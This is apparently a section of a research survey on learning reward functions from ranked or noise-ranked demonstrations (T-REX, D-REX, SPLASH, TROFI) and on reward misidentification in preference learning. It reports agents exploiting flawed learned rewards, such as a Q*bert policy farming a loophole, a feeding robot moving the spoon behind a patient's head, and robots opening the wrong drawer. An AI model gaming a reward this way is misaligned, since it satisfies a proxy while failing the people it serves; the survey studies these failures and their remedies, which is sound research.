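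### T-REX on Atari games

Brown and colleagues published the original T-REX experiments in 2019, using partly trained programs as demonstrators. For each of eight Atari games, they trained an agent on the real score with PPO, saved a copy every 50 updates, recorded 12 complete games by these copies, and ranked the recordings by score. The agent learned Seaquest so quickly that they saved a copy every 5 updates instead. In Enduro it scored nothing for the first 3,000 updates, so they began saving after 3,100.

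They masked the score, the number of lives, and other parts of the screen that could have revealed the ranking, such as the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider and the car's position in the race in Enduro.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy | Learned reward follows the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | closely |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | closely |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | closely |
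| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | weakly |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | weakly |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | weakly |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | closely |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | closely |

The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. Each figure is the best of three training runs, averaged over 30 plays. Picking the best run requires the true score, which a user of the method would not have. If the quality of runs followed a normal distribution, the best of three would on average lie 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best run can hardly explain a sevenfold gain in Breakout, but it could account for part of the smaller gain in Seaquest.

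The last column comes from a separate test. Brown and colleagues took trajectories much better than any demonstration and compared their true scores with the returns that the learned reward predicted. In five games, the two rose together well beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Space Invaders, the learned reward was highest for a screen with no aliens left, although no demonstration had cleared the screen. This test is better evidence of extrapolation than the final scores, because it doesn't depend on which policies PPO found.

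In Pong, the reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won, so the policy lost by only two points on average. In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. The policy scored zero, which the researchers attribute to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

The Q\*bert result is odd because the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The player hops around a pyramid while an enemy called Coily gives chase, and the policy had found a way to earn points repeatedly by making Coily jump off the edge, which none of the demonstrations did. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues describe this as a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. They also trained an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step, and it scored 17,074 on Q\*bert. Since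 T-REX's sigmoid makes every reward positive on Atari, its policy may have found the loophole mainly by staying alive. The T-REX score is therefore weak evidence that the ranking taught the network what matters in Q\*bert.

### Simulated robots and novice players

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible, and they varied how bad the demonstrations were. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best of the 9 worst demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5, and the policy T-REX learned from those 9 covered 46.9. When T-REX learned from the 24 worst, the best demonstration covered 89.9 and the policy covered 143.4. PPO trained on the true reward reached 199. These figures are averages over five training runs, so they don't have the selection problem of the Atari scores.

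In the early HalfCheetah demonstrations, the robot crawls, and the policy that T-REX learned from them made it crawl faster. T-REX learned a nearly optimal gait only from better demonstrations, in which the robot had begun to move upright. The reward thus extrapolated the robot's performance more than its gait.

T-REX did badly on the four-legged Ant. The robot covered a distance of 54.6 in the best of the 40 demonstrations, but only 7.3 under the T-REX policy, while PPO trained with the true reward reached 182. The learned reward matched the true reward less closely for Ant than for the other robots.

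In another test, novice human players provided the demonstrations, which were still ranked by the game's score. The policy far outscored the best human game in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice got 2,600, and less than half the best human score in Ms Pacman. Both are maze games in which the player has to balance several objectives, as in Hero.

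### How wrong the ranking can be

Ranking by the true score gives T-REX two advantages that people's rankings don't. The labels contain no mistakes, and the method's main assumption is nearly guaranteed to hold, since the score is a sum of rewards along the trajectory.

To see how much error T-REX tolerates, Brown and colleagues took the nine worst demonstrations for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and repeatedly swapped neighbours in the ranking. They ran nine trials at each level of error. Performance declined gradually and stayed fairly good until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine trajectories form.

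The result covers one robot and a mild kind of error. Each swap reverses a single pair of neighbours, so a handful of swaps mostly confuses trajectories of similar quality. It would take at least eight swaps to move the worst trajectory to the top. A ranker who misunderstands the task could make that mistake at once, and the test doesn't show what would happen then. (Brown and colleagues also collected labels from crowdworkers, whose errors need not follow this pattern.)

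### Ranking by time

When nobody supplies a ranking, trajectories can be ranked by the order in which a learner produced them, assuming that later attempts are better. Brown and colleagues tried this with the same robot demonstrations, sorting them by when PPO had produced them.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | Ranked by true return | Ranked by time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
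| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Policies learned from either ranking beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. Ranking by time is therefore a good substitute for ranking by true score here, but the learner being ranked was PPO training on the true reward, which tends to improve steadily. Timestamps from a person practising a task might carry less information about the true reward, because a person can plateau, pick up a bad habit or try something new that fails.

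*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well an observer can infer a learner's rewards under different assumptions about the learning. The observer sees only the learner's actions, while the learner also sees its rewards. The analysis doesn't involve ranking trajectories.

One assumption is that the learner has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed action shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn the best action by guessing, at each step, that it is the learner's previous action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 point more than the learner's.

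The observer isn't guaranteed to learn anything else. A learner that takes the same action every time has no regret if only that action is rewarded, or if all actions are rewarded equally. The observer can't distinguish these cases however long it watches, so every inference method has some reward function on which its error never shrinks. A learner that made informative mistakes before succeeding would reveal more, but the no-regret assumption doesn't require any mistakes.

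A learner's average shortfall can tend to zero without steady improvement. Suppose the learner makes bad attempts at trials 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later square number, and good attempts otherwise. The average shortfall tends to zero because the bad attempts become rarer. The first 100 trials contain 900 pairs of one good and one bad attempt, and the good attempt comes later in only 570 of them. If each pair is labelled by ranking the later attempt higher, 37 per cent of the labels are wrong, more than twice the error rate that T-REX handled on Hopper. A reward fitted to these labels would still favour good attempts.

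Much more is possible if the learner chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward) and its estimates approach the true rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can then work backwards from how often the learner has taken each action:

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \text{average of } \log p_t \text{ over all actions}\Big) + \text{constant}$$

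where *p*<sub>t</sub>(*a*) is the share of past steps on which the learner took action *a*. If the learner's cumulative error grows like the square root of the number of steps, so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the average error per step shrinks towards zero. The guarantee starts only once the learner has tried every action, it weakens if some actions are very rare, and the observer has to know β.

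As with noisy rankings, persistent mistakes make it possible to infer the sizes of the rewards. This method relies on the learner's long-run behaviour, in which the effect of early poor performance averages out, whereas T-REX with time-based ranking relies on the contrast between early and late behaviour.

### Ranking by added noise

D-REX does not need a ranker or a record of someone learning. It copies the demonstrator by behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It then adds noise by making the copy take a random action with probability ε at each step.

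On Atari, Brown and colleagues cloned a policy from 10 demonstrations per game and recorded 20 episodes at each of five noise levels, from ε = 0.02 to ε = 1. D-REX labels every episode with less noise as better than every episode with more, which gives 4,000 ordered pairs. The researchers cut 40,000 pairs of segments from these. For the robots, they started from a single demonstration and used 20 noise levels, ignoring pairs whose levels differed by less than 0.3.

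The procedure assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes the policy worse. Brown and colleagues support the second assumption with a count of mistakes. If the cloned policy takes the best action with probability *q* and there are many actions to choose from, a trajectory of *T* steps contains on average

$$T\,\big(1 - q\,(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

mistakes. With *T* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.6, that is 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. But the formula treats all mistakes as equal, and a thousand small ones can cost less than a single fall. An accompanying bound limits how much a noisier policy can lose, without showing that it must lose more. The stronger support is empirical. The researchers measured average performance at each noise level on two robots and seven Atari games, and it fell almost steadily until it reached the level of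 random play.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX policy | Reward of 1 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

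D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, again judged by the best of three training runs. It failed on Pong, where it scored −9.5 and copying the demonstrator scored 8.6. On Hopper, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's, did better than D-REX, scoring 2,700. D-REX's returns there varied widely, with an average of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574.

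Some of the successes are less impressive given the last column, which shows that an agent trained with a constant reward of 1 per step also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. Outscoring the demonstrator in these games is therefore weak evidence for the learned reward, although D-REX did score higher than the constant-reward agent in all three. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests, because an agent can prolong the game there by doing nothing. The constant-reward agent got almost no points in either, and D-REX beat the demonstrator in both.

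D-REX also had a problem with rewarding agents for staying alive. The learned reward was often slightly positive at each step, and some agents sat at the start screen to accumulate it. Brown and colleagues added four recordings of an agent that does nothing and ranked them below everything else. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task. In a dangerous situation, doing nothing may be the best choice, and the added recordings would then train the reward to penalize it.

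### When noise does not make behaviour worse

Performance doesn't always fall as noise increases. Brown and colleagues found that cloned policies often got stuck without any noise. In Breakout, for example, the player must press a button to release a new ball after losing one, and a policy that never presses it waits forever. They therefore set the lowest noise level on Atari to 0.02.

A demonstrator's bad habits cause a more serious problem. The careless owner of the delivery robot crosses the lawn on nine trips in ten and earns 6.1 on average. A robot that chooses at random, taking each route half the time, earns 6.5. Noise therefore improves the robot's behaviour, but D-REX labels the noisier trips as worse and learns to prefer the lawn. This example breaks the assumption that the demonstrator is better than random. However, a demonstrator can be better than random overall and still have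 one habit that is worse than chance, and D-REX would treat the loss of that habit as a decline.

One remedy is to estimate how performance changes with noise in each task. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay proposed this in 2020 as self-supervised reward regression. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) raises two objections to it. The method begins with adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation and tends to work badly when observations are complex. The user must also choose the shape of the curve relating noise to performance, such as a sigmoid, and a poor choice can bias the estimated returns.

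Crowley and colleagues use noise to rank trajectories, as D-REX does, but also check the labels. Their task is capture the flag between two teams of two boats. A person gives each boat high-level commands such as "attack", "guard" or "retreat", and the noise replaces these commands with random ones. They delete every pair in which the noisier game had the higher score or the better outcome. This removes wrong labels but requires the true score, so the labels no longer come from the noise level alone. They argue that a success criterion is often easy to write down even when a full reward is not.

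SPLASH also compares whole games instead of segments, keeping only one step in 40. Segments from a long game may show different parts of the task, such as defending a flag and stealing one, and Crowley and colleagues suspect that this contributed to T-REX's failures on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. SPLASH also drops the rule that the better segment may not start earlier than the worse one. In a contest, that rule can rank the end of a lost game above the opening of a noisier one, even though nobody had lost anything by then. SPLASH instead adds a term to the loss function that trains the reward to be higher for the final state of a won game than for an opening state, and lower for the final state of a lost game.

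Crowley and colleagues trained the reward network on games in which at least half the commands were subject to noise, then tested it on less noisy games and on games played by humans. Its predicted returns were much closer to the true scores than D-REX's were. During a game, the learned reward rose when the boats' own team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's reward fluctuated too much to show either change clearly.

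Crowley and colleagues did not train a policy on this reward. The real boats, which won one game, lost one and drew one on the Charles River in Boston, ran the cloned policy from the first stage. Those games therefore test only the cloning, although Crowley and colleagues present them as a sign that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for real tasks. Cloning high-level commands worked well in simulation, where the cloned policy won 99 of 100 games against a standard opponent. A policy cloned from low-level steering in the same demonstrations won 2.

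*Imitating the Imperfect*, from November 2026, instead infers the quality of each action from who produced it. Suppose one demonstrator acts well 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and both supply equal amounts of data. A good action then has a 90 per cent chance of coming from the first demonstrator, and a bad action a 10 per cent chance. A classifier that learns to guess the demonstrator therefore also learns to separate good actions from bad ones. The demonstrators' skill levels are unknown, so the method alternates between scoring the actions and re-estimating the skills. It can't tell which of the two groups is the good one, so an expert checks a few actions, five in the main experiments.

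The flawed actions in these experiments come from an early version of an agent in training. They are more realistic than random actions because, as the paper points out, a person's mistakes are usually better than chance. With six demonstrators whose skill ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, the final policies received at least twice as much reward as any baseline trained on the same data. The task was harder when skill ranged only from 5 to 15 per cent. If one demonstrator is at 5 per cent and another at 15, a good action has a 75 per cent chance of coming from the better one and a bad action has a 47 per cent chance, so knowing who took an action is much weaker evidence of whether it is good. At first, 43 to 79 per cent of the actions that the method marked as good were good. Updating the scores while the agent trained raised this to between 88 and nearly 100 per cent.

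None of the baselines learns from rankings, so the experiments don't show whether this method beats D-REX. The data also fit the method's assumptions exactly, because every simulated demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, whereas real demonstrators have different bad habits.

### Training on a fixed dataset

T-REX and D-REX need a simulator for the final run of reinforcement learning. *TROFI* instead labels every step in a fixed dataset with the learned reward, then trains a policy on it with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that penalises actions for differing from the recorded ones.

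The main tests use 12 standard datasets for three simulated robots, with behaviour ranging from mediocre to expert. The rankings again come from the true return of each trajectory. On a scale where an expert scores about 100 per dataset, TROFI scores 1,017 in total, compared with 992 for the same algorithm with the true reward and 583 for behavioural cloning.

The method's total exceeds the true reward's only when the share of trajectories ranked is chosen separately for each dataset. The experimenters tried ranking 100, 50, 10 and 5 per cent, and the total uses whichever worked best on each dataset. With the same share for every dataset, the totals are 960, 987, 971 and 963 respectively, all slightly below the true reward's. These results are still good, since ranking 5 per cent of the trajectories, which is ten in one Hopper dataset, gave 97 per cent of the true reward's total.

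On some datasets, training with the learned reward produced a better policy than training with the true one, because the training algorithm, TD3+BC, must estimate the long-run value of each action from limited data, and some rewards make this easier than others. On HalfCheetah data of medium quality, the correlation between estimated values and actual discounted returns was 0.56 with the learned reward and 0.14 with the true one. When the experimenters rescaled the true reward to resemble the learned one, the policy improved. Since rescaling leaves the best policy unchanged, the gain came from easier training. A higher score in offline tests therefore does not prove that a reward is more accurate.

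### Whether a wrong reward would do as well

An offline algorithm that stays close to recorded behaviour may do well even if its reward is wrong, because the recordings may already contain good behaviour. *TROFI* tests this with two baselines. In one, every step earns the same reward, and in the other, rewards are random numbers between −1 and 1.

| Reward given to the offline algorithm | Total over 12 robot datasets | Hopper, mixed early data | Hopper, expert data | City game |
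|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from rankings | 1,017 | 86 | 111 | 34.5 |
| True reward | 992 | 64 | 110 | 34.4 |
| None (behavioural cloning) | 583 | 20 | 112 | 33.8 |
| The same for every step | 436 | 25 | 95 | 33.1 |
| Random | 300 | 21 | 14 | 17.5 |

Across the whole benchmark, policies trained with wrong rewards score less than half as much as those trained with the true reward. On some datasets they come close, which the paper compares with a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues. Some datasets are therefore more informative than others. On Hopper data that an agent produced early in its training, the policy scored 86 with the learned reward and at most 25 with a wrong one, so the ranking clearly helped. On expert Hopper data, copying the recordings worked as well as anything else.

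The city game is a three-dimensional simulation in which a character has to reach a goal by riding a lift, crossing a bridge between buildings and shooting through a wall. The rankings in *TROFI* came from the game's carefully engineered reward, although the paper presents the game as a demonstration that human rankings can replace such a reward. A constant reward scored 33.1 and the learned one 34.5, so the game can hardly be used to distinguish a good reward from an uninformative one.

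The paper's test of ranking errors moved 20 per cent of the ranked trajectories to the wrong place. In the city game, the score fell from 34.5 to 33.8, which means little for the reason given above. On a HalfCheetah dataset, it fell from 92.5 to 90.0. A constant reward scores only 40 there, so the learned reward remained useful despite the errors.

Some datasets have the opposite problem, in that TD3+BC does badly on them whatever the reward. On 12 datasets for a simulated robot hand, its scores totalled 124 with the true reward and 128 with the learned one, while behavioural cloning's totalled 707. The learned reward's total rose to 588 when the planner was a different offline algorithm, implicit Q-learning. The low score of 128 is therefore due more to the choice of planner than to any fault in the ranking or the reward.

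## Tests in which an accurate classifier gives a bad reward

With the simulated robot hand, the planner did badly whichever reward it received. Reward misidentification is harder to notice than a failing planner, because the reward predicts held-out rankings well and the planner works. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of it. Earlier evidence was anecdotal, from Atari games, robot navigation and language models.

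### Causes and correlates

Their causal diagram divides what the learner observes into features that affect the true reward and nuisance features that do not. The two kinds can still be correlated in the data, because they share a cause or because of how the trajectories were collected. The true reward and the ranker's noise determine each label. The learner cannot tell from the data which features affect the reward. In a second version of the diagram, the reward also depends on features that the learner cannot observe.

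A nuisance feature that is correlated with the true causes helps the classifier predict labels, so it gets some weight in the reward. The feature keeps that weight when a new policy breaks the correlation. A classifier that uses only the true causes can also learn a bad reward if it combines them in a way that happens to work on its training trajectories.

### Three tasks and 52,326 pairs

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In the simplest, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on the person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it at six levels of randomness, from no random actions to only random actions. They formed 52,326 pairs from 324 recordings and labeled them all using the true reward. Another 60 recordings gave 1,770 test pairs.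 They then trained policies on the learned reward for a million steps, with three random seeds.

These are generous conditions. The labels had no errors, the recordings included expert behaviour, and the inputs contained everything the true reward depends on.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
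| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Learned return of those two policies | 45 and 3 | 277 and 124 | 17 and 10 |
| True return of those two policies | −43 and −6 | −27 and 129 | −47 and 248 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good policy, so the planner had found behaviour that scored highly under that reward. This rules out weak policy training as the explanation, because if the planner had failed to find good behaviour, the good policy would still have had the higher learned return.

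Increasing the training data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.06 to 0.60 in feeding, but only from 0.04 to 0.10 in reaching and from 0.00 to 0.01 in scratching. In reaching, the classifier's test accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent while the policy's true return fell from −13 to −43.

HalfCheetah, one of the robots on which T-REX did well, was an exception. With the largest dataset, the good policy scored far higher under the learned reward than the policy that training produced (816 against 191), so the failure there came from the planner. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. Success on running robots is therefore weak evidence about tasks whose reward combines several quantities.

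### The spoon behind the head

In the feeding task, the true reward penalises the distance between spoon and mouth, but the classifier learned something close to a signed distance. Let *d* be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the head, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Without its other terms, the true reward is −|*d*| per step, and the learned reward is roughly *d*.

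The true and learned rules give the same score to every trajectory that stays in front of the face, so comparing two such trajectories cannot distinguish the rules. For example, holding the spoon 5 cm in front of the mouth for ten steps scores −50 under both rules, and holding it 20 cm in front scores −200 under both. But holding it 20 cm behind the mouth for ten steps scores −200 under the true rule and +200 under the learned one, and the learned rule scores that higher than holding the spoon at the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

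The held-out pairs were unlikely to reveal this because they came from the same mixture of expert and random trajectories, which rarely go behind the head. If one trajectory in a hundred did, about 2 per cent of pairs would include one. A classifier could get all of those pairs wrong and still be 98 per cent accurate.

In the reaching task, the classifier correctly ranked a successful reach above a folded arm, yet the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the recordings, so it got a small positive weight. Even a small weight matters at high speeds. A weight of 0.1 would add at most 0.2 per step while speeds stay below 2, but 5 at a speed of 50.

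In both tasks, the classifier's accuracy on the compared trajectories did not predict the overestimates of reward that the planner found elsewhere. The recordings covered good behaviour well, which in theory is enough for the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues, but did not include the bad behaviour that a planner maximising the learned reward would reach.

### Inspecting a learned reward

One of the three diagnostic tools Tien and colleagues used was a saliency map, which shows how much the reward would change at each moment of a trajectory if each input rose slightly. In the feeding task, the map showed that increasing the front-to-back distance would raise the learned reward throughout the trajectory. With a correct reward, this effect would change sign as the spoon passed the mouth. A saliency map can be made without the true reward, but it needs inputs that a person can interpret.

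They also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards with EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which ignores differences of scale and potential shaping. The result depends on the states and actions chosen for the comparison. Finally, they trained a classifier to distinguish the recorded states and actions from those of the final policy, to estimate how far the policy had moved from the data. Both methods have limited practical use, since EPIC requires the true reward and the second method requires a finished policy.

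| Change | EPIC distance on the recordings | EPIC distance on the policy's own data |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward network | 0.233 → 0.210 | 0.598 → 0.707 |
| Noisy labels (feeding) | 0.165 → 0.136 | 0.130 → 0.164 |
| Hidden causes (feeding) | 0.165 → 0.684 | 0.309 → 0.699 |

A larger network and noisy labels both made the learned reward match the true reward more closely on the recorded trajectories, but less closely in the states the policy visited.

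### What makes misidentification worse

**Nuisance features.** On the reaching task, performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left more irrelevant inputs in the data, and removing all of them improved it drastically. On the feeding task, removing them did not help, because the signed distance came from a feature that matters.

**Model capacity.** Larger networks gave steadily better policies only for feeding with the largest dataset. On small datasets they gave worse ones.

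A simulated ranker that followed the Bradley–Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs, yet the resulting policies were much worse than with error-free labels. Models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy produced worse policies than some with 98.5 per cent. With unlimited noisy labels, a model can learn the sizes of rewards, but this advantage did not appear in these tests, which used finite data and a flexible network. T-REX had tolerated 15 per cent of pairs being mislabelled on Hopper, so tolerance of label errors evidently depends on the task. The other simulated rankers discounted earlier rewards, flipped a tenth of the labels at random, or skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad. Skipping these pairs did not lower test accuracy, but it made the policies far worse.

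**Hidden causes.** When the reward network in the feeding task could not observe the food, the success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.04. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. An agent that could not observe the food either, but trained on the true reward, succeeded 99 per cent of the time. A good policy was thus available without that information, but the learner could not infer a good reward without it. (The 0.97 is well above the 0.60 in the main experiment, so results for a fully informed reward vary a good deal.)

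The scratching task remained unsolved even after the researchers removed the nuisance features, gave the network every causal feature and used perfect labels. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. Performance rose sharply once they added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred. The network already had the information needed to compute this, but apparently relied on simpler correlations that were easier to learn.

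### When success rises too

A policy trained on a bad reward can still get better at its task, so watching its success rate may not reveal the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and trained it on scores from a general reward model for robots. *Robometer* (2026) introduces that model, which learns from comparisons of trajectories, estimates of progress and recordings of failures. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong openings by only 1.6, which is within measurement error.

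On the untrained policy's attempts, the reward model scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But it scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. The overall figure was still high because five failures in six achieved little and scored low.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that maximises reward minus β times a penalty for departing from the initial policy π<sub>0</sub>. At the optimum, the share of each outcome *c* is

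$$p_\beta(c) \propto p_0(c)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]$$

With light training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong drawers 0.61, against 0.32 overall, so both become more common at the expense of attempts that achieve nothing. If 1/β is 2 and every attempt gets the average score for its outcome, the formula gives an increase in successes from 17 to 30 per cent and in wrong drawers from 14 to 23 per cent. The trained policies reached 27 per cent successes and 25 per cent wrong drawers.

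This gives a check to run before training, in which someone labels the initial policy's attempts by outcome and compares the average score for each outcome. The check predicted the direction correctly in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. It needs a few hundred outcome labels but no new rankings. It would probably have missed the spinning arm, because it covers only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to count.

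### Remedies that need no new rankings

Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images it scores. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place and renders the images again. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing, because that drawer hasn't moved in the new images. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong openings by only 1.9. On a real robot arm, policies trained in simulation with the original reward opened the wrong drawer in 24 per cent of 120 trials, while those trained with the repaired reward did so in 11 per cent. Their success rates were almost the same. The repair needs a simulator during training, and it suits errors about which object to act on.

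A more general approach is to penalise the policy for leaving the training data. Tien and colleagues tried this by estimating how far each state and action lay from that data and subtracting the estimate from the reward, with four strengths of penalty. Performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the estimate too. They think other versions of the penalty might work. Deleting nuisance features is more reliable when someone knows which they are, but it cannot correct an error such as the one involving the signed distance.

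Unlabelled data can sometimes keep a model from relying on a spurious rule. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests this with lists of five foods that each contain an odd one out. A model trained only on lists of four fruits and one other food can succeed with the rule "not a fruit", but that rule fails on lists of vegetables, where the model did little better than guessing. Adding unlabelled lists of vegetables to the training data was enough for it to learn the right rule. For a robot, the equivalent would be unlabelled recordings of the final policy's behaviour, which don't exist until that policy has been trained.

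Other methods try to remove spurious information from the network's internal representation. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the causes of a language model's reward from features such as response length, and aims to make the reward insensitive to those features. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested such a method on data from two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, who tended to see different kinds of prompt. The method trains the representation so that a second network cannot guess the rater's objective from it. This improved accuracy on unusual combinations of prompt and objective when the data contained a few of them, but when the data contained none, every model scored below 55 per cent on them.

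The same researchers measured how much correlation harms an ordinary pairwise classifier. They defined the true reward of a response as a quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score, and hid both scores from the learner. They then tested each model on pairs in which the two qualities tended to conflict.

| Correlation between the qualities in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
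|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in the test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, qualities in conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The problem hardly shows up in the ordinary test. About half of the final gap of 9.8 points remains even with no correlation in training, perhaps because comparisons are closer when qualities conflict. The rest comes from the correlation. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew on, which is a standard one for language models. They conclude that changes to the model have inherent limits, and recommend collecting data in which the features vary separately.

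### Remedies that ask people for more

New labels help only if they distinguish the true goal from features that accompany it. Tien and colleagues added comparisons from the latest policy over 50 rounds, but misidentification persisted. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, instead chose which existing recordings to have labelled. In some of the grid-world tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Most recordings show the agent walking to the goal and stopping there, so a classifier can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal.

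Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list and estimates the uncertainty in the reward network's weights. It picks the recording whose place in the list would reduce that uncertainty most, then uses comparisons to insert it. With the same number of comparisons as the standard method, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava and from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty room. The evidence is moderate, since the gain was significant at the 5 per cent level in only one of six tasks. In a separate test, 2 runs in 25 failed with IMPEC and 6 in 25 with the standard method. The standard method matched IMPEC's consistency when given 1,500 random comparisons, five times as many as IMPEC used. Chen and colleagues kept label noise low and warn that the sorting may be sensitive to it.

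In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) choose questions about particular features. Their robot starts from demonstrations and detects which features the teacher neglected, such as the distance to a bystander. It also polls a language model on which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then discards its weight estimates for the neglected features, pushes the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero, and asks about pairs of trajectories that differ in the features whose weights are still uncertain. In simulation, this scored 13 per cent better than standard question selection after five questions. In a kitchen test, the standard method still carried a knife too close to a cat after ten questions. The approach assumes a linear reward and a list of candidate features, and mistakes in identifying the neglected or irrelevant features affect which questions the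 robot asks.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built tasks in which a robot must handle the larger of two cubes, and in each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training. With images as input, an ordinary classifier for the picking task was 83 per cent accurate on familiar pairs but only 17 per cent accurate once the colours were swapped, because it had learned to judge by colour rather than size.

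Their method adds a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of trajectory representations, and the training loss makes the preference depend on the part of the representation that lies along that direction. When trained on all four tasks together, the method averaged 98 per cent accuracy on swapped colours, compared with 32 per cent for ordinary classifiers trained on one task each. But the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so pooling the tasks was enough to weaken the link with colour. An ordinary classifier trained on all four tasks averaged 70 per cent, so pooling accounts for more than half the gain.

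Not every label needs a reason. In a version with numerical inputs instead of images, giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy on swapped colours from 54 to 78 per cent for the picking task. These reasons were synthetic and always correct, but real ones may be vague or wrong. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes that people instead rearrange the scene to show which objects and relations matter.

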